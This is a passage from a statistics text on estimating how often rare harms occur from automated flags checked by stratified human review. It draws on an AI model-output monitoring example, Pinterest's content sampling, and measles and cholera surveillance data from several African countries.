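A simple random sample would need about 2,200 reviews to match the precision that Neyman allocation achieves with 1,000. Finer strata would help a little more. If the company could split the medium stratum into halves with confirmation rates of 17% and 3%, the standard error would fall to 121.

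Some flags take longer to review than others. *Sampling Rare Populations* (Kalton and Anderson, 1986) gives the general rule, which is to divide each stratum's share by the square root of the cost of a review there. If high-scoring flags came from long conversations that took four times as long to read, the company should halve their sampling fraction relative to the others.

### What a bad pilot costs

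Neyman's formula requires the confirmation rates, which the company is trying to estimate. The company can use rough values from last month's reviews, an informed guess, or a *pilot*, a small first round of reviews in every stratum. Rough values are often good enough, because the standard error changes slowly near its minimum.

Rajadesingan, Budak and Resnick (2021), in *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)*, relied on guesses when they estimated how much discussion on Reddit is political. They sorted comments into ten strata by a classifier's score and assumed that the share of political comments in each was the midpoint of its score range. They therefore assumed 45% for comments scoring between 40% and 50%, but in forums not devoted to politics, human raters found that only 5.7% of these comments were political. The paper's published rates imply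 that the variance for the 8,000 comments from these forums was about 13% above the minimum. That is a small increase for such a bad guess, but proportional allocation, which needs no guesses, would have put the variance only about 18% above the minimum.

Rajadesingan and colleagues also gave every stratum at least 50 comments, because their guesses were uncertain. A minimum like this guards against the worst outcome of a bad pilot, which is a stratum that gets no further reviews. Suppose the company reviews 20 flags from each stratum in a pilot. If 1% of the flags in the low-scoring stratum are true cases, there is an 82% chance that its 20 pilot flags include none. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula assigns the stratum no further reviews. If the company then estimates the stratum's rate as zero, it misses 120 true cases, and the interval does not reflect the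 loss.

The opposite mistake increases the standard error much less. If one of the 20 low-scoring flags happened to be a true case, the pilot estimate of the rate would be 5%. The formula would then allocate 485 of the next 1,000 reviews to the low stratum instead of 300, and the standard error would rise only from 126 to 134. When in doubt, the company should assume that a rare stratum is more variable than it looks.

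Economists have studied the same problem in experiments, where a pilot helps decide how many people to put in the treatment and control groups. The variance formula has the same form, with groups in place of strata. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, showed that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can be less precise than an equal split. This can happen when the groups are about equally variable or when the outcome has high kurtosis, meaning that much of its variance comes from rare extreme values. Verdicts on rare harms have high kurtosis. If 1% of them are positive, the kurtosis is 98, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

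In *When and How to Pilot*, Yamin (2026) simulated pilots of 30 observations using data from four field experiments. In six of nine designs, the average loss of precision from following the pilot was infinite, because a pilot can leave a group with no observations in the main experiment. For two groups, Yamin proposes calculating a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and using each interval's midpoint in Neyman's formula. A small pilot gives wide intervals, which keep the division close to equal.

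The company could adapt this rule to its three strata. Suppose the pilot reviews 20 flags from each stratum and finds 12, 2 and 0 true cases. With exact 95% intervals for the rates, the rule divides the next 1,000 reviews into 184, 355 and 461, for a standard error of 132. The low stratum gets 461 reviews even though the pilot found no true cases there. Yamin recommends a pilot of about n^(2/3) observations from a total budget of *n*, or 100 out of 1,000. The proof concerns experiments with two groups, so this is only a guide for strata.

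The company can include the pilot's verdicts in the final estimate, so that much of the effort spent on them is not wasted. This slightly biases the estimate for a rare stratum downward, because when the pilot finds few true cases there, the company assigns the stratum fewer later reviews, and the pilot's low result then has more weight in the average.

### Giving every item its own chance of selection

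A monitor's score is usually continuous, so sorting flags into three strata discards information. The company could use more and narrower strata, each with its own sampling fraction. In the limit, every item has its own chance of selection. The system that Dobi and colleagues built at Pinterest works this way, drawing a daily sample from everything users viewed and not just from flagged content. Each item gets the weight

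w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where C is the number of views that day and *s* is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect selection, and both equal 1 in production. An item with twice the views and three times the score of another is therefore about six times as likely to be drawn. The estimator divides each sampled item's views by its chance of selection, just as the company counted each low-scoring true case 24 times.

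The constant ε is a small positive floor that keeps every item eligible for sampling. Without it, violations that the safety models scored at zero could never enter the sample, and reweighting could not correct for their absence. Items too new to have a score get a typical one, such as the day's median.

Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, using the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8, compared with weighting by views alone. Precision may have improved by less, because favouring risky items also makes the weights more unequal. Dobi and colleagues examined this trade-off in a simulation with 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, and samples of 10,000. When γ was 0, so the scores had no effect, about 50 of the sampled items were violations. Raising γ to 1 increased this to about 190 and narrowed the 95% interval by roughly 46%,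 about as much as labelling 3.4 times as many items. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. When γ was 4, about 2,000 of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as when γ was 1, and wider than when the scores had no effect.

Aggressive weighting fails because it rarely draws violations with low scores. If two items have the same number of views but one scores 0.9 and the other 0.1, the first is 9 times as likely to be drawn when γ is 1, and 6,561 times as likely when γ is 4. A low-scoring violation that does enter the sample stands for a very large number of views, so the estimate depends heavily on whether one is drawn. Kish's *effective sample size*, (Σa)² ÷ Σa², measures how unequal the weights are, where *a* is the number of views each sampled item stands for. In the simulation, it fell from 43% of the actual sample size when γ was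 1 to 8% when γ was 2 and about 1% when γ was 4.

Under Neyman's rule, an item's chance of selection should be proportional to its standard deviation, which for a rare harm is close to the square root of the probability of harm. If the score were an accurate probability, the best exponent γ would therefore be about 0.5. In the simulation, the probability of a violation rises much faster than the score, from 0.5% at a score of 0.5 to 72% at a score of 0.8, so a higher exponent works better there. Another company's scores may behave differently, so copying Pinterest's exponent would be a mistake. Dobi and colleagues recommend piloting γ at 0 and at 1 for a few days on each new policy. The team should then raise it only as far as needed to reach a target number of violations, while keeping the effective sample size above a set minimum.

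A score can also get worse over time as content changes. When the researchers degraded the simulated scores, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the intervals widened by 27% under moderate degradation and 63% under severe degradation. As with poorly chosen strata, a poor score adds variance but not bias, provided the labels are correct. The effective sample size hardly changed, so a team that watched only that figure would have missed the problem. The share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, which made it a better warning.

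### The smallest change a sample can detect

Companies often care less about the level of harm than about whether it has risen or fallen. The *minimum detectable change* is the smallest real change that a test would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%, while raising a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. For two independent estimates with the same standard error, it is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √2 × standard error ≈ 3.96 × standard error

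With Neyman allocation, the smallest month-to-month change the company could detect is about 499 true cases, or 26% of 1,920. With proportional allocation it would be 31%, and with a simple random sample 38%. The company would probably miss a 10% fall in harm. To detect one reliably, it would need about 4,500 reviews a month, even after the finite-population correction.

Pinterest labels far more items and can detect much smaller changes. It compares the averages of two seven-day periods, which makes the minimum detectable change about 0.76 times the half-width of a single day's 95% interval. This minimum was 6.0% in the policy area with 50,000 labels a day, 6.5% in the one with 100,000 and 5.0% in the one with 10,000. More labels did not always go with a smaller detectable change because the areas differ in how rare violations are and how well the scores predict them.

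The factor of 0.76 is a best case, because it assumes errors on different days are independent. Dobi and colleagues also found that in many policy areas, labelling decisions and changes in what people were posting moved the daily figures more than sampling error did. A larger sample cannot reduce either effect.

### When two phases are better than one

In a one-phase design, investigators skip the less accurate measure and apply the accurate check to a simple random sample of everything. This would be impractical for the company. Reviewers would expect to find only 0.2 true cases among 1,000 outputs drawn at random from the 10,000,000, and they would have to read more than a million outputs to reach a standard error of 126. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the two-phase design, because reviewing only flagged outputs leaves out the 80 harmful outputs that the monitor missed.

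In surveys of people, the first phase costs money too, and the advantage is often small. Let c₁ be the cost of the cheap measure for each person, c₂ the cost of the accurate one, and B the square root of the between-strata variance defined earlier. For the same total budget, the variance of the best two-phase design divided by that of a one-phase design is approximately

[√(c₁ ÷ c₂) × B + Σ W_h S_h]² ÷ [p(1 − p)]

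Suppose 5% of people have a disorder, and a questionnaire flags 20% of the population, including 80% of those who have it. If the questionnaire costs as much as a clinical interview, the two-phase design has a variance 25% higher than the one-phase design for the same budget. The variances are equal when the interview costs about 2.3 times as much as the questionnaire. The two-phase variance is 16% lower when the interview costs 6 times as much, 31% lower when it costs 40 times as much, and 40% lower when the questionnaire is free.

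These figures fit the advice of the statistician W. Edwards Deming, cited by Kalton and Anderson, who suggested in 1977 that the accurate measure should cost at least 6 times as much as the cheap one, and preferably 40 times or more. *The efficiency of two-phase designs in prevalence surveys of mental disorders* (Newman, Shrout and Bland, 1990) compared the designs using a mathematical model and a survey of 3,258 residents of Edmonton, Canada. It concluded that two phases can be more efficient in realistic conditions, but that in some applications the gain is too small to justify the extra complexity.

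The accuracy of the measure used to form the strata also matters, and missed cases reduce the gain from Neyman allocation more than false alarms do. Kalton and Anderson compare Neyman with proportional allocation when 5% of people have a trait. If investigators can identify a twentieth of the population in which half the people have the trait, Neyman allocation lowers the variance by only 15%, because the other half of the cases are scattered among everyone else. If they can identify a tenth that contains all the cases, so that half the people in it again have the trait, the variance falls by 90%.

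Deming's second rule for these missed cases is that, among the people whom the cheap measure clears, the share with the trait should be less than a quarter of the share in the whole population. The company's monitor meets this rule easily, since 0.0008% of unflagged outputs are harmful compared with 0.02% of all outputs. A monitor with a sensitivity of 40% would fail it, because 0.012% of unflagged outputs would be harmful. Unlike a health survey, the company pays almost nothing extra for the first phase, because it already runs the monitor on every output for other reasons.

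### Estimating the rate and finding cases

A review team usually wants to find harmful outputs as well as count them. Hand (1987), in *Screening vs Prevalence Estimation*, warned that a tool designed for one of these purposes may be poor for the other. Moving from proportional to Neyman allocation would serve both aims, roughly doubling the number of true cases the company's reviewers find, from 96 to 196, and improving the estimate. Spending 800 reviews on high-scoring flags, 150 on medium and 50 on low would find about 496 true cases, but it would raise the standard error to 227, which is worse than for a simple random sample.

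*Two-Phase Sampling for Simultaneous Prevalence Estimation and Case Detection* (2004) proposes a compromise between estimating prevalence and finding cases in medical studies. The investigator assigns different notional costs to examining people with and without the disease, then finds the most efficient design at those costs. Assigning a lower cost to true cases draws more of the sample from groups where the disease is common. The paper compares two versions of this method with Shrout and Newman's 1989 scheme and with the most efficient design for estimating prevalence alone. One version found the most cases but had the largest standard errors. The other found about as many cases as Shrout and Newman's scheme and appeared to do so more efficiently.

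The company could apply the same idea through the cost rule for Neyman allocation, by treating a review of a true case as costing a quarter as much as a review of a false flag. The average notional cost per review is then 0.55 in the high stratum, 0.925 in the medium and 0.9925 in the low, and the 1,000 reviews divide into 301, 426 and 273. Reviewers would expect to find 226 true cases instead of 196, while the standard error would rise only from 126 to 127.

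Tax authorities have a similar problem. The US Internal Revenue Service audits people to recover unpaid tax, but it also needs an accurate estimate of how much tax the whole population underreports. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson and colleagues (2022) worked with the agency and used past audit data to test whether one algorithm could choose audits for both purposes. The methods that put more weight on revenue tended to audit fewer correct returns. Auditing a correct return brings in no money, but an estimate for the whole population has to include such returns.

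## Blood tests for measles: inferring the status of untested patients

Clinics across Africa report patients with a fever and a rash as suspected measles cases, although rubella and several other infections cause the same symptoms. The symptoms are the flag, and the verification is a blood test for IgM, an antibody that appears early in an infection. *Use of Measles and Rubella Rapid Diagnostic Tests to Improve Case Detection* points out that without such tests, a country may conclude that measles is absent when the virus is spreading, or respond to a supposed measles outbreak that has another cause. But testing takes kits, transport and laboratory staff, so many patients go untested.

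Prada, Metcalf and Ferrari (2018), in *Improving measles incidence inference using age-structured serological data*, used the ages of tested patients to estimate how many untested patients had measles. They had records from three countries:

| Country | Years | Suspected cases | Tested for measles | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 2003–2014 | 52,282 | 56% | about 23,000 |
| Kenya | 2002–2011 | 17,625 | 95% | about 900 |
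| Zimbabwe | 2007–2011 | 3,428 | 87% | about 450 |

The method matters most in Ethiopia, where nearly half the patients had no test result. In Kenya, even the worst possible guess about the untested patients would change the count by only about 900.

### A confirmation rate for every age

Age is a convenient basis for strata because clinics record it for nearly everyone. It should also help predict the test result. People rarely catch measles twice, and vaccination protects many others, so older patients are less likely to have it. But they are also less likely to have rubella, for the same reasons, so the model has to allow for a confirmation rate that could rise or fall with age.

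Prada and colleagues sorted patients into 38 age classes, each two years wide except the last, which holds everyone over 75. Each class has its own confirmation rate, P_a, and the number of positive tests in the class follows a binomial distribution with that rate. The model then links each class to the next:

logit(P_a+1) ~ Normal(logit(P_a), σ)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln[P ÷ (1 − P)]. In the formula, each class's log-odds equal those of the previous class plus a random step whose typical size is σ. This is an autoregressive process, meaning that each value depends on the previous one. It lets the estimates for classes with few tests use data from neighbouring classes.

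The more tests a class has, the less the neighboring classes affect its estimated rate. Suppose the classes on either side of a given class have a confirmation rate of 20%, and σ is 0.5. If laboratories tested only four patients in the class and none had measles, the model's most probable rate for it is about 19%, although the raw rate is zero. If they tested 400 patients and 40 had measles, the most probable rate is about 11%, close to the raw rate of 10%.

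The company in the running example could link narrow bands of monitor scores in the same way. If reviewers had read 20 flags in a band and confirmed none, that band would then get a small positive rate instead of zero. This works for scores and ages because they have a natural order, but topics and languages have no obvious neighbours to borrow from.

Smoothing can also blur a real jump. In 2013 Senegal ran a vaccination campaign for children aged 9 months to 14 years (Jallow, Sadio and colleagues, 2022, *Measles and Rubella Incidence and Molecular Epidemiology in Senegal*). After such a campaign, the confirmation rate could change sharply at age 15. With few tests on either side of that age, the model would turn the jump into a gentle slope.

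### Adding up three groups of patients

To estimate the number of measles cases in an age class, Prada and colleagues add up three groups: patients who tested positive and have measles, patients who tested negative but have it anyway, and untested patients who probably have it. In symbols,

M_a = Binomial(positive tests, PPV) + [negative tests − Binomial(negative tests, NPV)] + Binomial(untested, P_a)

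PPV is the share of positive results that are correct, and NPV is the same for negative results. Each binomial term is a random draw. The published equation starts the middle term with 1 instead of "negative tests", presumably by mistake, since that would usually make the term negative. Prada and colleagues repeat the draws 200 times for each class and report the mean and the interval containing the middle 95% of the results.

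"Estimating the True Rate of Rare Harms from Automated Flags and Stratified Human Verification" assumes that the test has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 97%, so its false positive rate is 3%. Suppose a class has 1,000 patients, of whom 600 were tested, and 180 of those (30%) were positive. If a share *p* of the tested patients have measles, the expected share of positive results is 0.91*p* + 0.03(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.30 gives *p* = 30.7%, or about 184 patients. About 168 of them tested positive and 16 or 17 tested negative. The model then applies the 30% rate to the 400 untested patients, which adds 120 cases and brings the total to about 304.

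The untested group does not get the same correction for test errors. P_a is the share of patients who would test positive, while the first two terms count patients who have measles. In this example the difference is small, because correcting the rate would give 123 untested cases instead of 120. At other rates it can be large:

| Share of tests positive | Share who have measles | Error in the untested group |
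|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53.4% | 6% too low |
| 25% | 25.0% | none |
| 10% | 8.0% | 26% too high |
| 5% | 2.3% | 120% too high |

When 25% of tests are positive, the false positives exactly offset the missed cases. Below that, false positives outnumber missed cases, and the model adds too many untested patients to the count. The omission probably made little difference in these three countries. If 10% of Zimbabwe's tests were positive, the omission would raise the total by about 3%, because most patients had taken the test. It would matter much more in a country that had almost eliminated measles and tested few of its patients.

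The assumed accuracy is uncertain. The 91% sensitivity and 97% specificity are averages for commercial tests, which range from 87% to 96% in sensitivity and from 95% to 99% in specificity. When 10% of tests are positive, the estimated share of patients with measles is 5.8% if specificity is 95% and 10% if it is 99%. Intervals based only on the averages leave out this uncertainty.

Sensitivity also depends on when the patient gives blood. Prada and colleagues say that IgM is already high on the day the rash appears. But the World Health Organization's *Vaccine-Preventable Diseases Surveillance Standards* (2018) says that up to 30% of measles patients may test negative in the first 72 hours of the rash. If most patients come to the clinic early, a sensitivity of 91% is probably too high.

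### What the estimates change

In all three countries, the confirmation rate fell with age until about 15. In Zimbabwe it dropped from around 50% to 15%. The rate was highest among patients over 25, but the estimates for patients above 30 or 40 are uncertain because there were few of them.

In an average month, measles accounted for about 30% of suspected cases in Ethiopia and about 10% in Zimbabwe, so counting every suspected case would overstate measles roughly threefold and tenfold, respectively. The raw counts also obscure who catches measles. As vaccination reduces measles, the remaining cases tend to be older, and Prada and colleagues found this pattern among both the confirmed and the estimated cases. But the average age of suspected cases was about the same in all three countries, because so many of the patients did not have measles.

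Counting only confirmed cases caused a different problem in Ethiopia, where measles is known to return about once a year. Suspected cases followed this cycle, but confirmed cases did not. Prada and colleagues attribute this to opportunistic testing, which favoured places with better health services, where a yearly cycle was less likely. The cycle reappeared when they added the estimated cases among untested patients.

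This is a good reason to keep the untested patients, but it is weaker evidence for the model than it may seem. The model's confirmation rates vary by age but not by month. If twice as many untested children of a given age fall ill in March as in February, the model adds twice as many measles cases in March, even if the extra children have rubella. The estimates get much of their yearly cycle directly from the suspected cases, so they cannot independently confirm that cycle.

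Prada and colleagues found that the share of suspected cases due to measles rose sharply in months with many cases, especially in the countries with less measles. They were surprised by how many patients in those months seemed to have neither measles nor rubella. They suggest that another infection might spread at the same time, or that clinics report more patients of every kind during an outbreak. The model could also have contributed, because if it gives untested patients in an outbreak the average rate for the whole period, it will classify too many of them as not having measles. This effect must be small in Kenya, where nearly all patients took the test, but it could be larger elsewhere.

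### How few tests are enough

To test the model, Prada and colleagues randomly hid half of the test results. They fitted the model to the other half, predicted the hidden results, and compared the estimated age distribution with the real one. They repeated this 100 times, and searched for the smallest share of results the model needed.

They used two criteria for success. For the *total-error criterion*, they added up the absolute errors in all age classes and required the sum to be below 5% of the number of tested patients. For the *core-age criterion*, they found the age below which 80% of measles cases occurred and required the estimated number of cases up to that age to be within 10% of the real number. They also tried a simpler model with one confirmation rate for all ages. The table shows the smallest share of results that each model needed.

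| Model and criterion | Ethiopia | Kenya | Zimbabwe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-specific rates, total error | 3.9% | 1.5% | 10% |
| One rate for all ages, total error | 51% | 26% | 60% |
| Age-specific rates, core ages | 6.1% | 10% | 15% |
| One rate for all ages, core ages | 35% | 68% | 37% |

With age-specific rates, the model never needed more than 15% of the results. The simpler model could need far more, up to 84% in Kenya according to the paper's text, although the highest figure in its table is 68%.

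The comparison is about the age pattern of cases, though, not their total. If the tested patients are a random sample, a single rate gives an unbiased estimate of the total but assigns too few cases to some ages and too many to others. More tests do not correct the rate for those ages, and help only because fewer patients then need a prediction. A ministry that wanted only the national total would gain much less from the age-specific model.

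The total-error criterion is also lenient where measles is rare. If one tested patient in ten has measles, 5% of tested patients equals half the number of measles cases. The core-age criterion is more useful because it compares the error with the number of measles cases.

Testing 15% of patients is not necessarily enough for a small district, because precision depends mainly on the number of tests. In the core-age results, 15% of Zimbabwe's tested patients is about 450 people, and 6.1% of Ethiopia's is nearly 1,800. A district with 200 suspected cases would test only 30 people at 15%.

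Age may also predict test results less well elsewhere. Tahir, Ige and colleagues (2026), in *Measles and rubella seropositivity among suspected measles cases*, report results for 3,090 patients in north-western Nigeria, of whom 50.3% tested positive. The rate rose from 46.7% among children aged 5 and under to 61.1% among those aged 11 to 15, the opposite of the pattern that Prada and colleagues found. By the variance formula in the previous section, the five age groups account for only about 1% of the variance in these results. The seven states also account for about 1%, although their rates range from 39.8% in Kano to 63.0% in Zamfara. A country therefore needs its own tests to estimate its confirmation rates and may need better strata than age.

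### Who gets tested in practice

The validation has a more basic limit. Prada and colleagues chose the hidden results at random from patients who had taken the test, so within each age class the results were missing at random by design. The validation therefore shows that the model can predict results for people like those whom clinics test, but not that untested patients are like them.

There are good reasons to think that untested patients differ from tested ones. WHO recommends a blood sample from every suspected patient unless the patient has an *epidemiological link*, meaning that the illness fits in time and place with a confirmed case. It asks countries to rely on such links especially in confirmed outbreaks and where collecting or transporting samples is extremely difficult. Jallow and colleagues explain that in Senegal, an investigation team usually arrives after three or more positive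 tests in a district. In large outbreaks, vaccination takes priority over sampling every suspected patient. Testing therefore falls when a patient with a rash is most likely to have measles.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. In each of 11 quiet months, a district has 100 suspected cases, all in the same age class, and 10% of them are measles. Then it has an outbreak month with 1,000 suspected cases, and 60% of them are measles. Its clinics test 80% of patients in the quiet months and 20% in the outbreak.

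| Period | Suspected | Tested | Positive | Real measles cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 quiet months | 1,100 | 880 | 88 | 110 |
| Outbreak month | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 600 |
| Year | 2,100 | 1,080 | 208 | 710 |

Suppose the test is perfect. The confirmation rate for the year is 208 in 1,080, or 19.3%. Applying it to the 1,020 untested patients adds about 196 cases, for a total of 404, which is 43% below the true total of 710. Hiding half of the test results at random would not reveal this error, because the hidden results would have about the same rate. Using a separate rate for each month would correct the estimate, provided that the tested patients in each month were typical of that month.

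The company would make the same mistake if a new way of bypassing its model's safeguards caused a sudden rise in flags while the number of reviews stayed the same. It would then need to stratify by week as well.

Official counts are often based on the opposite assumption about untested patients. *Performance of National Measles Case-Based Surveillance Systems in The WHO African Region* reports that African countries recorded 359,019 suspected cases between 2012 and 2016 and collected blood from 202,126 of the patients. The tests confirmed 39,806 measles cases, but the countries reported 200,027 confirmed cases because they also confirmed cases by epidemiological links and typical symptoms. These other methods account for 160,221 cases, slightly more than the 156,893 patients who gave no blood. In effect, the countries counted nearly all the untested patients as having measles.

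If those patients had measles as often as the ones who gave blood (19.7%), they would add only about 31,000 cases, and the total would be about 71,000 instead of 200,000. The real number is probably between the two. Many untested patients were part of confirmed outbreaks, so 19.7% seems too low for them. But the rules for a link can be loose. In Namibia, a patient counts as linked if they live in the same district as a laboratory-confirmed case, or an adjacent one, transmission is plausible, and the confirmed case's rash began within the previous 30 days (Masresha, Shibeshi and colleagues, 2024, *On the Path to Measles and Rubella Elimination Following Rubella-Containing Vaccine Introduction*). A child with rubella could easily meet that definition during a measles outbreak. The different routes to confirmation are still in use (*Progress towards measles and rubella elimination in Lesotho,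 2011–2025*).

Some places have almost no tests from which to estimate a rate. Namibia aims to have at least 80% of its districts investigate a suspected case with a blood sample each year, but it reached this target in only 5 of the 14 years from 2010 to 2023. In 2021, only 18% of districts did so, and any estimate for the rest has to rely on data from elsewhere. Testing is more complete in WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, where *Progress of Measles and Rubella Surveillance in the Context of Measles Elimination* reports that every country except Somalia has a system for testing all the suspected cases it identifies. Somalia tests only a limited number.

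### Choosing patients by lot

Researchers could learn more from existing records by hiding results in a way that imitates real gaps in testing. They could hide all the results from outbreak months and predict them from the quiet months, or hide whole districts and predict them from their neighbours. Large errors would show that age alone is not enough to predict a patient's status. Small errors would be reassuring, but the check would cover only months and districts where some patients were tested.

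A *randomised testing rule* would address the problem directly. When an outbreak is too large to test every patient's blood, each clinic would test a set fraction, such as one patient in ten, chosen using a list of random numbers drawn up in advance. The fraction could vary by district, month and age as long as the clinic recorded it. Doctors could still test anyone whose treatment depended on the result. Those patients would form a separate, fully tested stratum, like the worst-looking flags in the company's review queue.

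The number of tests could be modest. Suppose an outbreak has 5,000 suspected cases and 60% of a random sample test positive. With 500 tests, an approximate 95% interval for the number of patients who would test positive is 2,800 to 3,200. With 100 tests, it is about 2,500 to 3,500. A ministry that tested 2,500 patients at its best-equipped clinics would get a narrower interval, but that interval might not describe the other 2,500.

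Random testing would also measure the bias in ordinary testing. A ministry could run both for one season and compare patients of the same age, district and month. If 60% of the randomly chosen patients tested positive, but only 40% of those clinics chose as usual, the ministry would know that its usual figures were too low. It might then be able to correct the figures for earlier years, if testing practices had not changed much.

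Even when patients are chosen at random, some will refuse, and drawing blood from infants is difficult. Patients tested too early may test negative despite having measles, so WHO recommends considering a second sample if a negative one was taken in the first three days of the rash. A clinic that follows up only some of these patients would reintroduce some of the selection bias that the random draw removed.

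### The same problem with cholera

Prada and colleagues suggest combining symptoms with test results from a subset of patients for many other diseases, including those that cause diarrhoea. An obvious candidate is cholera, which health workers suspect when a patient has acute watery diarrhoea. Many other infections cause the same symptom, but a laboratory can look for the cholera bacterium in a stool sample. A few positive samples are enough to show that cholera has reached a district. To estimate how many of the suspected patients have it, the ministry also needs to know how the clinics chose whom to test.

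With cholera, the error could easily go in the opposite direction from the error with measles. Suppose a district has 10,000 suspected cases. Cholera is present in 80% of the 2,000 patients with severe dehydration and 30% of the other 8,000. That makes 4,000 real cases. If clinics test only the severe patients and the ministry applies their rate to everyone, it will report 8,000 cases, twice the real number. Age-specific rates would not correct this if severe patients were more likely to have cholera at every age. The clinics would have to record severity for every suspected patient and test some of the milder patients too.

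## Events that look like the harm

Of the company's 20,000 flags, 18,080 are false, and the calculations so far have treated all false flags alike. Many of them come from look-alike events, the equivalent of rubella in measles surveillance. Others do not resemble the harm at all, such as a garbled answer that happens to get a high score. The flags in stratum *h* therefore divide into three groups:

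N_h = T_h + L_h + F_h

Here T_h is the number of true cases, L_h the number of look-alikes and F_h the number of other false flags. Suppose the 6,000 flags in the company's medium stratum consist of 600 true cases, 3,000 look-alikes and 2,400 other false flags.

The company can estimate T_h without knowing L_h or F_h. If reviewers read n_h flags at random, they expect to confirm n_h × T_h ÷ N_h of them, and multiplying by N_h ÷ n_h gives T_h again, whatever the false flags consist of. Their number affects only the precision. Without the finite-population correction, the earlier variance formula for one stratum can be rewritten as

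Var(estimated true cases) = T_h × (N_h − T_h) ÷ n_h

so each extra false flag makes the estimate a little less precise. This result requires a new random sample for each period, and reviewers who can tell the look-alike from the harm. Look-alikes cause errors when either is missing.

### Reusing an old confirmation rate

Suppose one of the company's customers runs a security exercise, in which its staff attack its own systems with permission. The exercise adds 6,000 harmless flags to the medium stratum, for a total of 12,000. If the company reuses last month's confirmation rate of 10%, it will estimate 1,200 true cases there, twice the real number. A fresh sample of 300 flags would yield about 15 confirmations, or 5%, and an estimate of 600. The standard error for the stratum would still rise from 104 to 151, and the company would need about 633 reviews to bring it back to 104.

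When the exercise ends, the error becomes an undercount. Applying the 5% rate to the usual 6,000 flags would give 300 true cases, half the real number.

Records from Uganda show how much the mix of flags can change. *Rubella IgM epidemiology in the pre-rubella vaccination era in Uganda* (Bagenda, Mulogo and colleagues, 2020) analysed 15,296 suspected measles cases from 2007 to 2016. Overall, 27.8% tested positive for rubella, but the share was 11% in 2010 and 40% in 2015. If everything except rubella had stayed the same, applying the 2010 measles confirmation rate to 2015 would have overstated measles by 48%. The rubella share also varied with age, from 19.5% among children under 5 to 40.8% among those aged 5 to 15, so a change in the ages of suspected cases could have a similar effect.

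### Look-alikes that rise with the harm

Conditions that increase a harm may also increase the events that look like it. The same mosquitoes spread dengue, chikungunya and Zika, which have similar symptoms, and *Reported circulation of Zika and re-circulation of Chikungunya in Dengue-endemic Dhaka, Bangladesh* reports all three viruses in 2024. The response to a harm can also create look-alikes. *Implications of Measles Inclusion by Commercial Syndromic Polymerase Chain Reaction Panels* (Thomas, Hartley and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 5% of people get a rash after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. If a ministry vaccinated 100,000 children to stop a measles outbreak, it could expect about 5,000 rashes from the vaccine while measles was still spreading.

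Something similar could happen to the company if newspapers reported a new way to get dangerous instructions from its model. Some readers would try it, while journalists, teachers and worried parents would ask harmless questions about it. Suppose the medium stratum grows from 6,000 flags to 12,000 in a month. The table gives three possible explanations.

| Explanation | True cases | Look-alikes | Other false flags | Expected confirmations in 300 reviews |
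|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security exercise | 600 | 9,000 | 2,400 | 15 |
| Twice as many users | 1,200 | 6,000 | 4,800 | 30 |
| New attack in the news | 2,400 | 7,200 | 2,400 | 60 |

The number of flags is the same in every row, so it cannot show which explanation is right. A random sample of 300 probably can, because chance typically moves the number of confirmations by only 4 to 7. The company should also check the total number of outputs, because if twice as many people use the model, the number of true cases doubles but the prevalence stays the same.

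The harm and its look-alikes also may not rise and fall together. *Spatiotemporal transmission dynamics of co-circulating dengue, Zika, and chikungunya viruses in Fortaleza* found that the three diseases clustered in different places and at different times within one Brazilian city, so a rise in dengue there would have been a poor guide to whether Zika was rising.

### When the look-alike passes verification

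If reviewers wrongly confirm a share *f* of the look-alikes but make no other mistakes, the estimate for a stratum centres on T_h + f × L_h instead of T_h. During the security exercise, the medium stratum contains 9,000 look-alikes. If reviewers took 5% of them for real attacks, the company would estimate about 1,050 true cases instead of 600. More reviews would narrow the interval but leave it centred on the wrong number. A later section covers reviewers' random slips.

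In South Africa, rubella can look like measles in test results, because a rubella infection can falsely raise a patient's measles IgM antibody reading. Rubella is common there because the routine vaccination programme does not cover it. *Measles incidence in South Africa* (Yousif, Hong and colleagues, 2022) reviewed results for 22,578 patients from 2015 to 2020. Laboratories had confirmed 401 measles cases, but 116 of those patients also tested positive for rubella. Officials usually count such patients as having both diseases, to avoid missing the start of a measles outbreak.

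Yousif and colleagues therefore reported the incidence with and without these patients. With them included, the incidence was about 1.1 cases per million people in both 2018 and 2019, just above the measles elimination target of less than one per million. Without them, it was 0.5 in 2018 and 0.4 in 2019. Excluding these look-alike cases made less difference in 2017, when an outbreak had made measles more common, and lowered the figure only from 3.6 to 3.2.

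The true figure may not lie between the two, because some of the 116 patients may have had measles and some of the other 285 may not have had it. In *Measles and Rubella Diagnostic and Classification Challenges in Near- and Post-Elimination Countries*, Filardo, Crooke and colleagues (2024) explain that measles IgM tests can also react to antibodies against parvovirus B19 and human herpesvirus 6, two other common causes of childhood rashes.

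A PCR test avoids this cross-reaction by detecting the virus's genetic material, but a standard PCR test also detects the live, weakened virus in the measles vaccine. Thomas and colleagues studied 1,548 PCR panels that doctors in the United States had ordered from a single laboratory. Each panel tests for several causes of rash. Seventeen were positive for measles, and the investigators attributed all of them to the vaccine. The 14 children with available records had all received it, typically 12 days before the test, and none had a known exposure to measles. This is strong circumstantial evidence, although only two samples had genetic follow-up, and one of those was inconclusive.

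Laboratories can add a second test that detects only the vaccine virus. Anderson, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a dual-target measles virus PCR assay and testing trends*, used such a pair of tests at a US laboratory and found that of 16 patients with measles virus, 10 had the vaccine strain and 6 had ordinary measles. The second test can miss a vaccine virus that has mutated, so the result looks like ordinary measles. *Measles vaccine virus mutation following vaccination in a healthy child* describes such a case in Ontario.

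### When one event fits both descriptions

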